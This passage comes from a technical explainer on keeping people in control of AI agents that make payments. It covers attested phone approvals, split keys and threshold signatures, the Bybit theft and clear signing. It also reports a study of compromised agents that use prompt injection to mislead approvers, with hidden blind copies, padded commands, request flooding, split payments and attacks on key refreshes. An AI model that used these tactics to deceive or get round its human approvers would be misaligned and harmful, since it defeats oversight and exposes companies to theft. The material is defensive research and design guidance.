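Duo Mobile comes closer because it shows the request on the phone and can require a fingerprint. But the activation code appears on the office computer, so an agent that reads it could register its own key. Duo may check attestations internally, but the bank would have to trust Duo that it does. The "yes" entries for Duo's display and input are also generous, because its code isn't public and Breckenridge and colleagues gave it the benefit of the doubt.

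The World app can confirm that a live person is present by comparing a selfie with a stored image, but by default the user only taps the screen. The agent's computer sends the setting that turns the selfie check on, and the resulting proof doesn't show whether the check took place.

### Countersign

The Countersign prototype achieves strong I-HITL on ordinary Android phones and iPhones, given some assumptions about the operating system. Its core logic takes about 800 lines of code for the service and 150 for each phone app, which suggests that existing approval apps could add the same protections with little new code.

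On Android, the phone generates the signing key in secure hardware. The attestation shows the bank which app created the key, that the key can't leave the hardware, and that every use requires a biometric check. A separate Google service confirms that the app is genuine and the operating system unmodified. To approve a payment, the manager reads it in the app and uses the fingerprint or face sensor, and the phone uses the key to sign the exact text on the screen. The app also prevents other apps from drawing over the request.

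On iPhones, Apple's App Attest service certifies a key and confirms that it belongs to a genuine copy of the app. That key can't require Face ID, so Countersign creates a second key that can, and uses the first key to sign the second's public part. The bank therefore has to trust that the app made the second key require Face ID, whereas on Android the hardware certifies the biometric requirement. App Attest also doesn't show that the operating system is intact. Apple's *Secure your apps with App Attest* mentions new signals in iOS 27 for stronger checks, which may narrow this gap.

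The display is the weakest part on both systems. The secure hardware can verify that a biometric check succeeded but not what was on the screen. An attacker who controlled the operating system could show the manager one payment and have the key sign another.

Checking the operating system at registration can't detect a later compromise of the phone. On Android, Countersign requests a new verdict from Google with every approval, but the verdict can't reveal a compromise that happened since the phone last started. On iPhones, the check gives no protection after registration. The bank must also trust Google or Apple, and a new phone can't register while their servers are down. The prototype has no way to recover a lost key.

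### Android Protected Confirmation

Android once had a feature that solved the display problem. Danisevskis (2018), in *Android Protected Confirmation*, described a prompt that ran completely outside the main operating system. An isolated part of the phone displayed the payment and collected the user's answer, and a key reserved for such prompts signed the text the user had seen. Even an attacker with full control of Android could not change the text or fake the approval. Insulet, an insulin pump maker, tested the feature for confirming doses.

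Google's *Protected confirmation implementation* sets rules for phone makers. Nothing the main operating system controls can be allowed to operate a physical confirmation button. The prompt must ignore input for at least one second, so that someone already tapping the screen doesn't approve it by accident. If the text doesn't fit on the screen, the phone must cancel the transaction. These would be sensible rules for any device that reviews an agent's requests, although a long contract or software release wouldn't fit on the screen, so the device would have to cancel it.

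Google (2023) announced plans to test the feature with customers of the Swiss bank UBS, but it never spread far beyond Google's own Pixel phones. Google later deprecated it. Google's *Deprecating the aidl for Android Protected Confirmation* explains that phone makers found it expensive to maintain and few apps used it, and acknowledges that the more common alternatives, such as keys that require a fingerprint, are less secure. Google's reference page for developers still described the feature in February 2026, but a company choosing phones for its managers can't count on it.

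Breckenridge and colleagues ask phone makers to bring back a protected prompt. Until then, a hardware wallet or token with its own screen protects large payments better than a phone does, although someone has to buy and carry it.

### When the device holds a share

A split key doesn't change how the manager approves a payment on the phone. If the agent can fake the manager's approval, the phone sends a partial result for a payment the manager never saw, and the agent's server completes the signature. So the phone still needs a trusted display and an input that software can't operate.

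In I-HITL, the bank registers the phone's own public key and checks the phone's signature on every approval. With a split key, the bank instead registers one ordinary public key for the company and later receives ordinary signatures. A dishonest agent could generate both shares on its server and give the bank the resulting public key, as with the imitation phone in the proof of Theorem 7. The bank could not detect this from the public key or any later signature, so someone has to check at the start that the public key depends on a share that only the phone has.

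The phone must generate the share itself to make this check possible. Breckenridge and colleagues note that attestation covers only keys created inside the device. If the company splits an existing key and loads one share onto the phone, the phone may be able to show that the share can't leave, but it can't show that no other copy exists. Sambrook and Sovio make the same distinction for hardware that stores complete keys. Such hardware can import an existing key and refuse to release it, but the strongest guarantee applies only to keys generated inside the hardware.

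For a Schnorr key, the check uses the public part of each share. In the earlier example, the server's share was 9 and the phone's was 8, so their public parts are 2⁹ mod 23 = 6 and 2⁸ mod 23 = 3. Multiplying 6 by 3 gives 18, the company's public key. If the phone's attestation covers the 3, an administrator can do this multiplication and confirm that the bank is registering 18.

The server could still cheat by choosing its public part last. If the agent wants the whole private key to be 7, which has the public key 13, and the phone's public part is 3, it can announce 12 as the server's public part, because 12 · 3 = 36, which is 13 modulo 23. The administrator's multiplication gives the expected result, but the agent can sign with 7 without contacting the phone.

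With full-size numbers, the agent wouldn't have the exponent that produces the 12. If it did, it could subtract that exponent from 7 to get the phone's share. The administrator should therefore require a zero-knowledge proof that the server holds its own share, which the agent can't provide for the 12.

The check is simpler for an RSA key like Smart-ID's, whose public modulus is the product of the phone's modulus and the server's. If the attestation covers the phone's modulus, the administrator only has to confirm that it divides the public modulus exactly, as 33 divides 2,805 (33 × 85) in the earlier example. If it does, every signature requires the phone's key, however the server chose its own.

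This arrangement could also avoid the PIN problem that arises when the agent's server counts incorrect guesses. The phone's secure chip could keep its RSA key whole and check the PIN or fingerprint itself. The app would pad the number for the longer modulus, and the chip would have to apply its key to the result without adding padding of its own.

Phones are less suited to holding shares of a Schnorr or ECDSA key. Their secure hardware can produce a complete ECDSA signature, but it isn't built to compute FROST's partial results. An app could encrypt the share with a hardware key and decrypt it in ordinary memory each time it signs. The attestation would then cover the app and the hardware key but not the share, so trust in the share would depend on the app, as trust in Countersign's second key does on an iPhone. An attacker who compromised the operating system could copy the share. A purpose-built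 app on a hardware wallet might prevent this by generating and using the share inside the wallet's secure chip.

Delegation is also harder to detect with a share. If a manager copied the share to the agent's server, the whole key would be there and the bank wouldn't notice. So the attestation should also show that the share is encumbered. The bank could ask for this evidence when it registers the company's public key, or the company could have an auditor check it on a computer the agent can't reach. If the phone's maker later revokes the attestation key or discloses a flaw in the secure chip, the company should create a new signing key.

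## Whether the reviewer can catch a bad action

A manager with a secure phone can still approve a bad payment. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier research to list four things that a person overseeing an AI system needs: enough knowledge of the system and of what an intervention will do, the power to intervene, control over their own actions, and the right motives. The share on the phone gives the manager the power to stop a payment but none of the other three, and fatigue or a threat can leave a manager effectively unable to use that power.

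Even a careful manager will approve a bad payment if the screen shows false details, or shows the real ones in a form the manager can't read. A readable request doesn't help if the manager approves it without looking. All three problems contributed to the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025.

### The Bybit theft

Bybit kept a large amount of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, in a wallet controlled by a smart contract. This program on the blockchain released money only under fixed rules. According to Cyfrin, a blockchain security company, the contract required signatures from three of six people. Each signer had a complete key, but the arrangement served the same purpose as a split key because no one could move the money alone.

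On February 21, the company began a scheduled transfer from this wallet to one connected to the internet. The same day, Bybit (2025) announced that an attacker had altered the contract's logic and masked the signing interface. More than 400,000 ether and related tokens, worth over $1.5 billion, had gone to an unknown address. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to the North Korean government.

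The signers reviewed transfers on a website run by Safe, the wallet's provider. In a statement from the Safe Ecosystem Foundation, Safe traced the attack to a developer's compromised computer, which the attackers used to propose a disguised transaction. Outside investigators found no flaw in the wallet's contracts or the website's source code. A week after the theft, Bybit (2025) reported that its investigators had found no sign of a break-in at the exchange. The attackers didn't need to steal a signing key, because three authorized people signed the transaction that gave them control.

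Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, was the last of the three to sign. Cyfrin reports that he checked the website's address and the destination on the page, and both looked correct. He admitted that he did not fully check the details on his Ledger hardware wallet. Checking them might not have helped much. American Banker quotes him as saying that this kind of transfer "doesn't exactly show the destination; it shows a lot of code".

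Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) reconstructs what the signers probably saw. The operation type, which is 0 in an ordinary transfer, was 1 in the malicious transaction. A 1 means a delegate call, which runs another contract's code with the wallet's authority. The destination address was also different. Some hardware wallets can label the fields of such a request, but they couldn't explain the long string of code inside it. Even a signer who read every character would have needed to know why an operation type of 1 was dangerous.

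A safer procedure was for a signer to decode the transaction on their main computer, confirm that its hash matched the one on the hardware wallet, and then decode it again on a separate computer. Trail of Bits estimates that this takes several minutes per transaction and thinks that few users, if any, do it routinely. The extra time is reasonable for an exchange moving more than a billion dollars, even though it is a lot to ask of someone exchanging $50 worth of tokens.

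### Clear signing

Blind signing means approving data that the signer can't interpret. The main response on Ethereum is ERC-7730, a standard format for files, called descriptors, that wallets use to interpret a contract's data. Sourcify's *Introduction to ERC-7730* gives the example of a token amount stored as a 1 followed by 18 zeros. This may mean a single token, but the wallet can't determine that without the token's identity and number of decimal places. A descriptor supplies this information, along with a short label such as "Send".

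Trail of Bits shows the difference for an exchange of one currency for another:

| Data in the request | What the wallet can display with a descriptor |
| --- | --- |
| amountIn: 500000000000000000 | Swap 0.5 ETH |
| amountOutMin: 800000000 | For a minimum of 800 USDC |
| slippageBps: 100 | 1% slippage protection |
| deadline: 1715157000 | Valid until May 8, 2024 at 8:30 AM |

The hardware wallet does the translation itself, so a compromised computer can't change the result without changing the transaction. But the translation is only correct if the descriptor is. Anyone can submit a descriptor to the public registry, and Sourcify stresses that being listed there is not an endorsement. Auditors and wallet makers can sign statements that a descriptor matches its contract, and each wallet decides whose statements to accept. The signer therefore has to trust these auditors and wallet makers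 instead of the website.

Ledger wrote the first version of the format. Bruikman (2026), in *Clear Signing*, announced its launch as a shared standard on May 12, with the Ethereum Foundation hosting the registry. Around that time, Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, reported that Ledger's wallets already supported it and that more than 40 protocols, including Safe, had published descriptors. Trezor (2026) has since added it to several of its hardware wallets. Coverage is still small compared with the millions of contracts Sourcify hopes to reach. Sourcify is asking other wallet makers what is keeping them from supporting the format, including whether their devices have enough memory and screen space for the descriptors.

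If a contract has no descriptor, a Trezor wallet shows a warning and falls back to blind signing. This is a serious gap when an AI agent prepares the transaction, because a compromised agent could choose a contract without a descriptor. A phone that holds a key share should refuse such requests, just as Android Protected Confirmation canceled any that didn't fit on the screen. Ledger's *Clear sign your Earn smart contracts* sets a similar rule for apps that let users earn interest or rewards. Ledger rejects such an app if even one of its contract calls lacks a readable display. If the phone refused these requests, the company using the agent couldn't use new or obscure contracts.

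Clear signing might have prevented the Bybit theft. A wallet could have shown the signers a delegate call to an unfamiliar contract when they expected a transfer to their own company. They would still have had to read the wallet's screen and trust it over the website.

A bank payment is easier to display than a contract call, since it consists mainly of an amount, a name and an account number. But a €40,000 payment that pairs the right supplier's name with a thief's account number is just as readable. The manager can spot the problem only by comparing the number with a reliable record. The phone could make this comparison and warn the manager when a supplier's account number is new.

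### Who writes the description

In many agent systems, the agent writes the message that asks for approval. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) measured how much this matters by comparing the agent's description with a card that a separate gateway builds from the actual request.

In one example, a user asks an agent to email a report to the user's boss. The compromised agent adds a blind copy to an outside address and accurately describes everything except the copy, so a reviewer who reads only the description has nothing to object to. But the card lists both recipients in its title.

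An agent can mislead the reviewer even when the card shows the right data. It could put thousands of blank characters in front of a harmful command to push it off the screen, or name a field "Verified by client" so that it looks like part of the card. The gateway therefore replaces runs of blank characters with a visible marker, keeps names chosen by the agent in a separate section, and puts the agent's explanation in a box labeled as untrusted.

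With other software, developers have to handle these problems themselves. Kodathala and colleagues tested the approval forms in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to tools. A payment of 10 to one account and 10,000 to another produced identical approval requests, and both went through once the form was accepted. The protocol's specification already recommends a different method for sensitive requests.

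For a larger test, the team used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads. The test covered 609 pairs of a user's task and a planted instruction. In each, the agent claimed to be doing what the user had asked while requesting the attacker's action.

No people took part. The approvers were programs that followed fixed rules, and the results depend heavily on the rule:

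| Simulated approver | What it saw | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compares everything shown with the user's task | Agent's description | 54% |
| Compares everything shown with the user's task | Card with the agent's explanation | 3% |
| Believes the agent's explanation if there is one | Card with the agent's explanation | 54% |
| Believes the agent's explanation if there is one | Card without the explanation | 5% |

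The drop from 54% to 3% applies to an approver that never overlooks a difference. Kodathala and colleagues call this an upper bound on what any person could do. The remaining 3% were actions that the gateway allowed without requesting approval. For an approver that trusts the agent's words, the card made no difference until the team removed the agent's explanation. A company that builds an approval app should probably leave the explanation out, or at least make the manager tap to see it.

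Showing only part of the request also lets more attacks through. The team built a third program that misses details at assumed rates, such as a changed name in an email address one time in five. When the agent described its actions honestly, this program approved 20% of attacks if it received only the recipient and the amount, and 6% if it received the full card. The short version left out extra recipients and the text of emails.

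All of these approvers knew what the user had asked for, an advantage the finance manager may lack. A manager who tells an agent to handle the month's invoices doesn't know in advance what each payment should be. If the agent also supplies the copy of the invoice that the manager checks, it can put the same false account number in both the payment and the copy. The phone should therefore fetch the invoice and the supplier's details from a system that the agent can't edit.

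In the experiments, a trusted card on the agent's own computer worked as well as a separate device, except in a few cases that involved standing approvals. But the agent never tampered with the computer's display in these tests. False information on a computer screen deceived Bybit's signers, so the result is a poor argument for doing without a separate device.

### Language models as reviewers

Some companies already let a language model approve an agent's requests in place of a person. Kodathala and colleagues gave 15 current models from nine vendors 23 malicious requests and 11 harmless ones that looked slightly suspicious. The models caught 30% of the malicious requests when they saw only the agent's description, and 98% when they saw the card. The lowest score with the card, 90%, was well above the highest score with the description alone, 52%.

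All 15 models approved the email with the hidden blind copy when they read the agent's description and rejected it when they read the card. The models did well without the card when the description revealed the attack. They caught 96% of requests with a lookalike web address, because the agent had repeated the address in its message. With the card, the models did worst on requests in which the agent had replaced a detail with a plausible alternative, missing 12% of them.

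With the card, the models also rejected 16% of the harmless requests. Most of these rejections came from a flaw in the test: the team had filled email bodies with text such as "report placeholder", and the models reasonably objected to sending that instead of a report. Without these cases, the rate would have been about 2%. Real requests can contain similar oddities, such as a draft marked "test", and each may delay a legitimate payment.

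Unlike the simulated comparisons, this experiment used reviewers that companies can deploy, but we can infer little from it about human reviewers. A model reads the twentieth card of the day as closely as the first, and it always reads to the end. Showing the agent's explanation alongside the card did not measurably worsen the models' reviews, but a busy manager might read the explanation and skip the card.

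### Repeated requests

An agent that fails to get a bad payment approved can ask again. If the manager misses 20% of bad requests and each attempt is independent, at least one of three attempts succeeds 49% of the time, and at least one of ten succeeds 89% of the time. The agent can also make the manager less careful by sending a large number of requests.

When nothing limited the number of requests in the simulations, flooding always succeeded against the approver that sometimes overlooks details. Kodathala and colleagues then limited each session to one open request and six calls a minute, merged identical requests, and locked the agent out after three refusals. Flooding still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time. These limits reduce the number of attempts but don't make the reviewer better at judging each one.

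Developers can't assume their tools include even these limits. None of the seven common agent frameworks and protocols the team tested restricted the number of approval requests within a run. In five of them, a single step by the model could open 20 requests at once.

With a split key, the phone has to enforce the limits, because the agent's server could ignore any limits set on it. The phone could also record refusals and show the manager that a new payment closely resembles one they rejected ten minutes earlier. After several refusals, it could stop responding until someone has investigated.

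### Asking less often

Approval requests can wear a reviewer down even if the agent is honest. A manager who has approved 50 good payments in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be bad. The company could ask only about the payments that matter, but it would then have to accept the rest without review.

Kodathala and colleagues simulated this trade-off with an approver who becomes more likely to say yes with each request in a session. Under their central assumptions, 62% of attacks succeeded when the system never asked for approval and 35% when it asked about everything. Asking only about amounts and new recipients did slightly better, at 31%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded (25 of the 31 percentage points) used actions that no longer needed approval. The best policy depended on how quickly the approver was assumed to tire, so a company shouldn't rely on these figures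 to choose a policy. But they suggest that asking less often can shift attacks to unreviewed actions without stopping many of them.

A limit on the size of unreviewed payments is easy to get around. If the manager reviews only payments above €10,000, the agent can send €40,000 in five payments of €8,000. In the simulations, splitting payments this way always worked until the gateway also limited the number and total value of actions in a ten-minute period. With those limits, it never worked. The phone should keep its own running total. An agent could still spread the payments over several weeks, so the company also needs a limit for longer periods.

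SUDP also allows standing approvals, which are another way to reduce requests. In the simulations, an agent tried to use one for a different recipient. With the approver that overlooks details, the attack's success rate fell from 20% to zero, because the gateway automatically rejected the changed recipient. With an approver that approves 30% of requests without reading them, the rate rose from 30% to 70%, because one careless approval also covered later payments. Standing approvals are a reasonable choice for a supplier's fixed monthly fee if the manager sets them up carefully, but a company shouldn't let an agent propose them when the manager is busy.

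### Second reviewers and delays

If two managers each miss a bad payment one time in five, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both miss it only one time in 25. But mistakes can easily become related, as they did at Bybit. It required three signers, but NCC Group, a security company, found that the attackers had altered what all three saw on the same web interface. A fourth signer using that website would probably have made no difference. The last signer may also assume that the others have already checked.

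A second reviewer is more useful if they have a different source of information from the first. One manager could review the payment on the phone's screen while a colleague looks up the supplier's account number in the purchasing records and calls the supplier if it has changed. This takes more staff time, and payments wait until both people are available. The second check makes sense for a €40,000 payment to a new account but is excessive for a routine €200 bill.

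A language model could also review nearly every payment. Kodathala and colleagues paid $8.48 for about 6,500 model decisions, or roughly a tenth of a cent each. The model would need the actual payment order and independent records, because it would miss most attacks if it relied on the agent's description. It could point out discrepancies to the manager or block a payment, but the manager's approval should still be required. Otherwise, an attacker who fooled the model would no longer need to fool a person. Even with that requirement, the manager might stop reading once the model has found no problems.

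Delays give people time to notice a mistake. The phone could wait a day after the manager's approval before sending its partial result, and the manager could cancel during that time. The agent couldn't shorten the wait. Zhou got an emergency call about the theft 30 minutes after he signed, when the money was already gone.

A delay alone might not have saved Bybit, because people probably noticed the theft only when the money left the wallet. Someone would have had to use the time to decode the transaction on a separate computer. A company that adds a delay should also decide who will check the payment in that time and what they will check it against. Some payments can't wait a day, and an agent trying to avoid the check could describe its payment as urgent. The company could require a second person's approval for urgent payments, so that claiming urgency leads to more review.

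## How many shares to make, who holds them, and what happens when one is lost

A second manager needs their own share to take part in signing, and each extra share changes which holders can sign without the others. The company has to decide how many shares to make, how many a signature needs, and where to keep each one, including the backup.

### The counting rule

Suppose a signature needs *t* shares and the agent can use *a* of them. The agent needs people only if *a* is less than *t*, and then it needs *t* − *a* contributions from them. If people can use at least *t* shares without the agent, they can also sign on their own, for example when the agent's server has broken down.

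| Arrangement | Shares the agent can use | Does a signature need a person? | Can people sign without the agent? | Shares the company can lose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2-of-2: agent's server and manager's phone | 1 | Yes, the manager | No | 0 |
| 2-of-3: server, phone, and backup in a safe | 1 | Yes, the manager or whoever opens the safe | Yes | 1 |
| 2-of-3: server, phone, and backup in a folder the agent can read | 2 | No | Yes | 1 |
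| 3-of-5: server and four managers | 1 | Yes, two of the four | Yes | 2 |
| 3-of-5: two servers and three managers | 2 | Yes, one of the three | Yes | 2 |

The second and third rows differ only in where the company keeps the backup. In the earlier 2-of-3 example, the key was 6 and the shares modulo 11 were 10 for the server, 3 for the phone and 7 for the safe. Suppose someone photographs the backup and saves the picture to a shared drive. The agent now has 10 at position 1 and 7 at position 3. The value drops by 3 over two steps, so the slope is 4 modulo 11, and going back one step from 10 gives the agent the whole key, 6. Nothing changes on the manager's phone, so the manager has no reason to suspect anything.

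A backup can also be a copy of an existing share. Two devices with the same share count as one signer, according to a guide to split-key wallets from THORChain, a network for exchanging cryptocurrencies. With 2-of-2, keeping a copy of the phone's share in the safe protects the company if the manager loses the phone, but people still can't sign without the server. If the agent finds that copy, *a* rises from 1 to 2.

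### What the agent can use

Safe, which provided the wallet in the Bybit theft, publishes advice for companies whose agents propose transactions. Its *Human approval for AI agent actions* describes a setup in which the agent is one signer and at least two signers must approve. It recommends 2-of-3, 3-of-5 or 5-of-7 so that one lost key doesn't lock the account. Each signer has a complete key instead of a share, but the counting works the same way. If the agent signs, these options require approval from one, two or four people, respectively.

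In Safe's sample code, the agent creates the account and enters the addresses of two human signers. The company should check the list of signers before it puts money in the account, because an agent that entered a second address of its own could reach the threshold alone.

An agent may be able to use a share it never sees. Vultisig, which develops split-key wallets, offers two setups for agents, both of which can be 2-of-2. In a "secure vault", the agent holds one share and a person's device holds the other, and the person approves each transaction by scanning a QR code. In a "fast vault", Vultisig's server holds the second share. According to Vultisig's *The Custody Wars Are Over. Everyone Lost* (2026), the server adds its half of the signature when a request arrives with the vault password. An agent with its own share and the password can therefore use both shares without a person. Vultisig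 states this openly and recommends the fast vault only for limited, everyday sums. Its documents describe the product's design but don't show how well it resists attack.

The same article describes a secure vault in which the agent has no share. The agent proposes a transaction, and two of the owner's three devices sign it. This is safer if the agent's server is hard to protect, but the owner has to use two devices for every payment. If the agent has a share, the owner needs only one phone to approve a payment, and a thief who has only the phone still can't sign.

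Fireblocks customers face a similar choice. Fireblocks' *Perform DRS process* describes a key split into three shares, two of which Fireblocks keeps with cloud providers. The third is either in the mobile apps of the customer's authorized staff or on a server that runs a co-signing program. A customer who wants a person to review every payment needs either to keep the third share in the mobile apps or to use a co-signing program that waits for a person's review.

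Backups need the same scrutiny. Vultisig's *Fast Vault* explains that when someone creates a fast vault, Vultisig emails them the server's share in a password-protected file. If a company backed up the manager's share this way, an agent that sorted the manager's mail would need only the password to use the share.

Vultisig's *Backup & Recovery* advises against emailing shares to yourself and suggests keeping one in each of Google Drive, iCloud and Dropbox. This protects well against a thief who breaks into one account, but an agent that works in the manager's browser may be logged in to all three. For a company with such an agent, offline storage in a safe is better. If the backup is encrypted, nobody should type its password on a computer the agent can read.

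### Lost shares and absent managers

With a 2-of-2 key, losing one share makes the key useless. The International Association for Cryptologic Research, the main academic society for cryptographers, had this problem with a 3-of-3 key in November 2025. *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025) reproduces its announcement. Three trustees each held a share of the key for decrypting the result of the society's election, and the society required all three shares so that no two trustees could collude to read individual votes. One trustee lost their share, so nobody could learn the result.

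Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) identifies the trustee as Moti Yung, who had co-written one of the main papers on replacing lost shares. The society reran the election with a 2-of-3 key, so losing one share would no longer matter, but two trustees could now collude.

The consequences of losing a key depend on what it protects. The company in the payment example can register a new public key with its bank, which takes some time and paperwork. If the key controls money on a blockchain, the money may be impossible to move again. If it's a decryption key, the company loses every sealed secret that it hasn't stored elsewhere.

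A manager who is ill or on a flight causes a smaller problem, but a more common one. Safe warns that collecting approvals can take minutes or hours. A deputy with a share would help, but would also give the agent a second person to try. Suppose each manager is available 90% of the time and, as in the earlier example of two reviewers, independently approves one bad payment in five:

| Who must approve | Chance that enough managers are available | Chance that a bad payment passes if the agent asks everyone |
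| --- | --- | --- |
| The only manager | 90% | 20% |
| Either of two managers | 99% | 36% |
| Both of two managers | 81% | 4% |
| Any two of four managers | 99.6% | 18% |

The last column assumes that everyone answers. Adding a deputy who can approve alone nearly doubles the agent's chance of success, because a mistake by either person is enough. Requiring two of four managers to approve is better on both counts than having one manager, though it takes more of the managers' time. The company could also make one refusal block a payment until the managers have talked. Secret sharing doesn't do this by itself, so the phones would have to send refusals to each other over a connection that the agent can't interrupt.

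An outside firm can hold the spare key. The Paypers' *TOPPAN, BitGo trial decentralised key management* describes a trial from August to October 2026 that used three keys. The client held the main signing key, the custody company BitGo held a second key for countersigning, and the Japanese company TOPPAN stored a backup. When the companies simulated the loss of one key, the other two were enough to transfer the assets. If an agent used the client's key, how well this arrangement checked the agent would depend on whether a person at BitGo reviewed each transaction before countersigning it.

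*Provably Unforgeable Threshold EdDSA with an Offline Recovery Party* describes a similar arrangement for a split key. The user and a custodian normally sign together, and if the user loses their share, the custodian and a recovery service can restore access. The recovery service stays offline so that it doesn't have to take part in every signature. Being offline also makes its share harder for an agent to reach.

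### Replacing the phone

In the 2-of-3 example, the other two holders can recreate the phone's share without rebuilding the key. The phone's position is halfway between those of the server and the safe, so its share is half of 10 plus half of 7. Modulo 11, half of 10 is 5 and half of 7 is 9, because twice 9 is 18, which leaves a remainder of 7. The two halves add up to 14, which reduces to 3, the phone's old share.

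Sending the two halves directly would be a mistake, because whoever received both could double them and recover the other two shares. The holders first have to mix them:

1. The server splits its 5 into 2 and 3 at random, and sends the 3 to the device that reads the backup.
2. The backup device splits its 9 into 4 and 5, and sends the 4 to the server.
3. The server adds its 2 and 4 and sends the new phone 6. The backup device adds its 3 and 5 and sends 8.
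4. The new phone adds 6 and 8 to get 14, which is 3.

The new phone can't work out the original halves from the 6 and the 8.

The agent could misuse this procedure by reporting a lost phone and having the share sent to a device it controls. Whoever opens the safe should therefore meet the manager in person and check the new phone. Breckenridge and colleagues write that a person who loses a device must repeat a procedure like the original enrollment, either to restore an encrypted copy of the key from a trusted party or to create a new key. They warn that approval apps often fall back on text messages or enrollment from a backup. These shortcuts may be acceptable for ordinary logins, but an agent that can use one doesn't need to break the phone's security.

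Attestation also can't show that a restored share has no other copy. For large payments, the company should therefore use the backup only to keep paying suppliers while it creates a new key and registers it with the bank.

### Refreshing shares

If someone stole the phone, the thief may have a working copy of its share, so recreating the same share isn't enough. The company can instead give every holder a new share of the same key. *Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) does this by adding to the original line a random line that has height 0 at position 0. The sum still has the key at position 0, but its slope is different.

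Each holder picks a random slope for its own line and privately sends every other holder the height of that line at their position. Suppose the server picks 1, the phone picks 5 and the backup device picks 8. The total slope is 14, which is 3 modulo 11, so the holders add 3, 6 and 9 to their shares:

| Holder | Position | Old share | Amount added | New share (modulo 11) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
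| Agent's server | 1 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Manager's phone | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Backup in the safe | 3 | 7 | 9 | 5 |

The server's new share is 2 and the phone's is 9, a rise of 7. Subtracting 7 from 2 gives −5, which is 6 modulo 11. The key is still 6, so the bank doesn't need a new public key.

Combining an old share with a new one gives the wrong key. A thief who copied the 7 from the safe last year and takes the server's 2 today would calculate a key of 5. To get the right key, the thief has to steal two shares between the same two refreshes. Herzberg and colleagues give the example of a secret that must last five years. Refreshing its shares every week reduces the time an attacker has to one week. But someone would have to open the safe every week to replace an offline backup, so a company that keeps one will probably refresh less often.

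This protection works only if the holders erase their old shares, because the old 10 and 7 still give 6. In an example from Blockchain Commons' *Resharing Shares*, Alice and Bob replace Eve with Carol in a 2-of-3 group. Eve's old share remains valid, so if Bob secretly keeps his, he and Eve can sign.

The example shows that Vultisig's *Vault Reshare* is correct to warn that old shares "can still sign with each other" after resharing. Vultisig's *Backup & Recovery* contradicts this warning by stating that old backups become invalid.

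As with mediated RSA, new shares don't help if the agent may already have an old one from the phone or the safe. The agent's server could have kept its own old share, 10, and either of the other two old shares would complete the key. In that case, the company needs a new key. The company should also destroy old backups after each refresh, because the counting rule applies separately to each set of shares.

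### Sabotage during setup and refreshing

A refresh can fail halfway. *Attacking Threshold Wallets* (Aumasson and Shlomovits, 2021) describes an attack on a wallet library in which one participant sends valid data to some holders and invalid data to others. Some holders then replace their shares while the rest keep the old ones, and the two groups can't sign together. The library's developers responded by making every holder wait for confirmation from all the others before saving anything.

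Kudelski Security's *Audit of ING's Threshold ECDSA Library* (2021) found that a new holder could abuse this repair. In its example, four holders, any three of whom can sign together, add a fifth. The newcomer tells two of them that the process succeeded and the other two that it failed. Neither pair can then sign without the newcomer, who can demand money for helping.

An agent's server could try the same thing in the 2-of-3 example. If it gets the phone to save the new 9 and the backup device to keep the old 7, those two shares give 2 instead of 6. The server has both its old and new shares, so it can still sign with either device, but the phone and the backup can no longer sign without it. The company can guard against this by keeping the old shares until the phone and the backup have made a test signature together.

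The server could also interfere when the company first creates the key. Trail of Bits' *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* (2024) disclosed that in ten implementations, one participant could secretly raise the threshold by contributing a polynomial of higher degree than agreed. In the 2-of-3 example, using a parabola instead of a line would make all three shares necessary, so people could no longer sign without the agent. An even higher degree would make the key unusable. The software can prevent this by checking how many values each participant publishes. The company can also detect it by making a test signature with the phone and the backup before relying on the key.

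### Several people

Companies often divide a sensitive task so that no employee can complete it alone. Ethereum IPTF gives the example of a bank that issues a bond under a 2-of-3 policy, with one share each for operations, compliance and treasury. Operations starts a transfer and compliance approves it. If an agent does the work of the operations desk, someone in compliance or treasury still has to agree. But if treasury runs the same agent on its own computers, that agent may be able to use two shares. The company should therefore count how many shares each AI system can reach, rather than how many departments hold shares.

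An ordinary threshold scheme also treats all holders alike. In a 3-of-5 scheme where the agent holds one share and four managers hold the rest, any two managers can approve the agent's payment, even if both are from the same team. Any three managers can sign without the agent. To require approval from a particular role, such as the compliance officer, the company can first split the key into two parts that are both needed to sign. It would give one part to the compliance officer and divide the other among the remaining holders. The compliance officer could then veto any payment, and the company would need a backup of the officer's part.

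Someone who wants to force a payment through has to bribe or threaten *t* − *a* people, the number the agent needs. In a 2-of-2 scheme, that is one manager. Requiring two managers who work in different places makes coercion harder, but the agent can identify both because it sends them the requests. If a threatened manager gives in, the phone can't detect that the approval was forced. A colleague who can cancel the payment during a delay protects against coercion better than a more secure phone does.

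Each holder also has to know what their share is for. Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira (2024) write that the trustees who hold election keys rarely understand their responsibilities clearly. A manager who thinks of the share as just another login may copy it to a new laptop or delete it with an old app. The company could rehearse a lost-phone recovery once a year to remind holders what their shares do and to check whether the backup still works.

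Holders who refuse to sign can block every signature if together they have more than *n* − *t* shares. In a 2-of-2 scheme, one holder is enough, so a departing manager or a compromised agent could refuse to approve anything until the company met a demand. Blocking takes two holders with a 2-of-3 key and three with a 3-of-5 key.

A bank's customer can deal with such a holder by registering a new key. On a blockchain, the company has to arrange in advance how the assets can be released. Ethereum IPTF suggests either a rule that releases them after a set time or a transaction that the holders sign beforehand. Bitcoin Design's *Time-based recovery* describes a wallet with a time rule, which combines a normal 2-of-3 scheme with a separate recovery path that the owner has to renew regularly.

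An exit like this needs the same care as a backup. If the agent can use the recovery keys, it only has to wait until the path opens. A transaction signed in advance is less risky because its destination is fixed. If that destination is an account only people can use, an agent that found the transaction could send the money there early but could not send it to itself.

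## Signed approval objects

A company that doesn't want to distribute and recover shares can keep the signing key whole and control its use instead. For example, a payment service can keep the key on a server that the agent can't reach and sign a payment order only if the finance manager has approved it. The manager's phone uses its own key to sign a record of the exact payment, creating a signed approval object.

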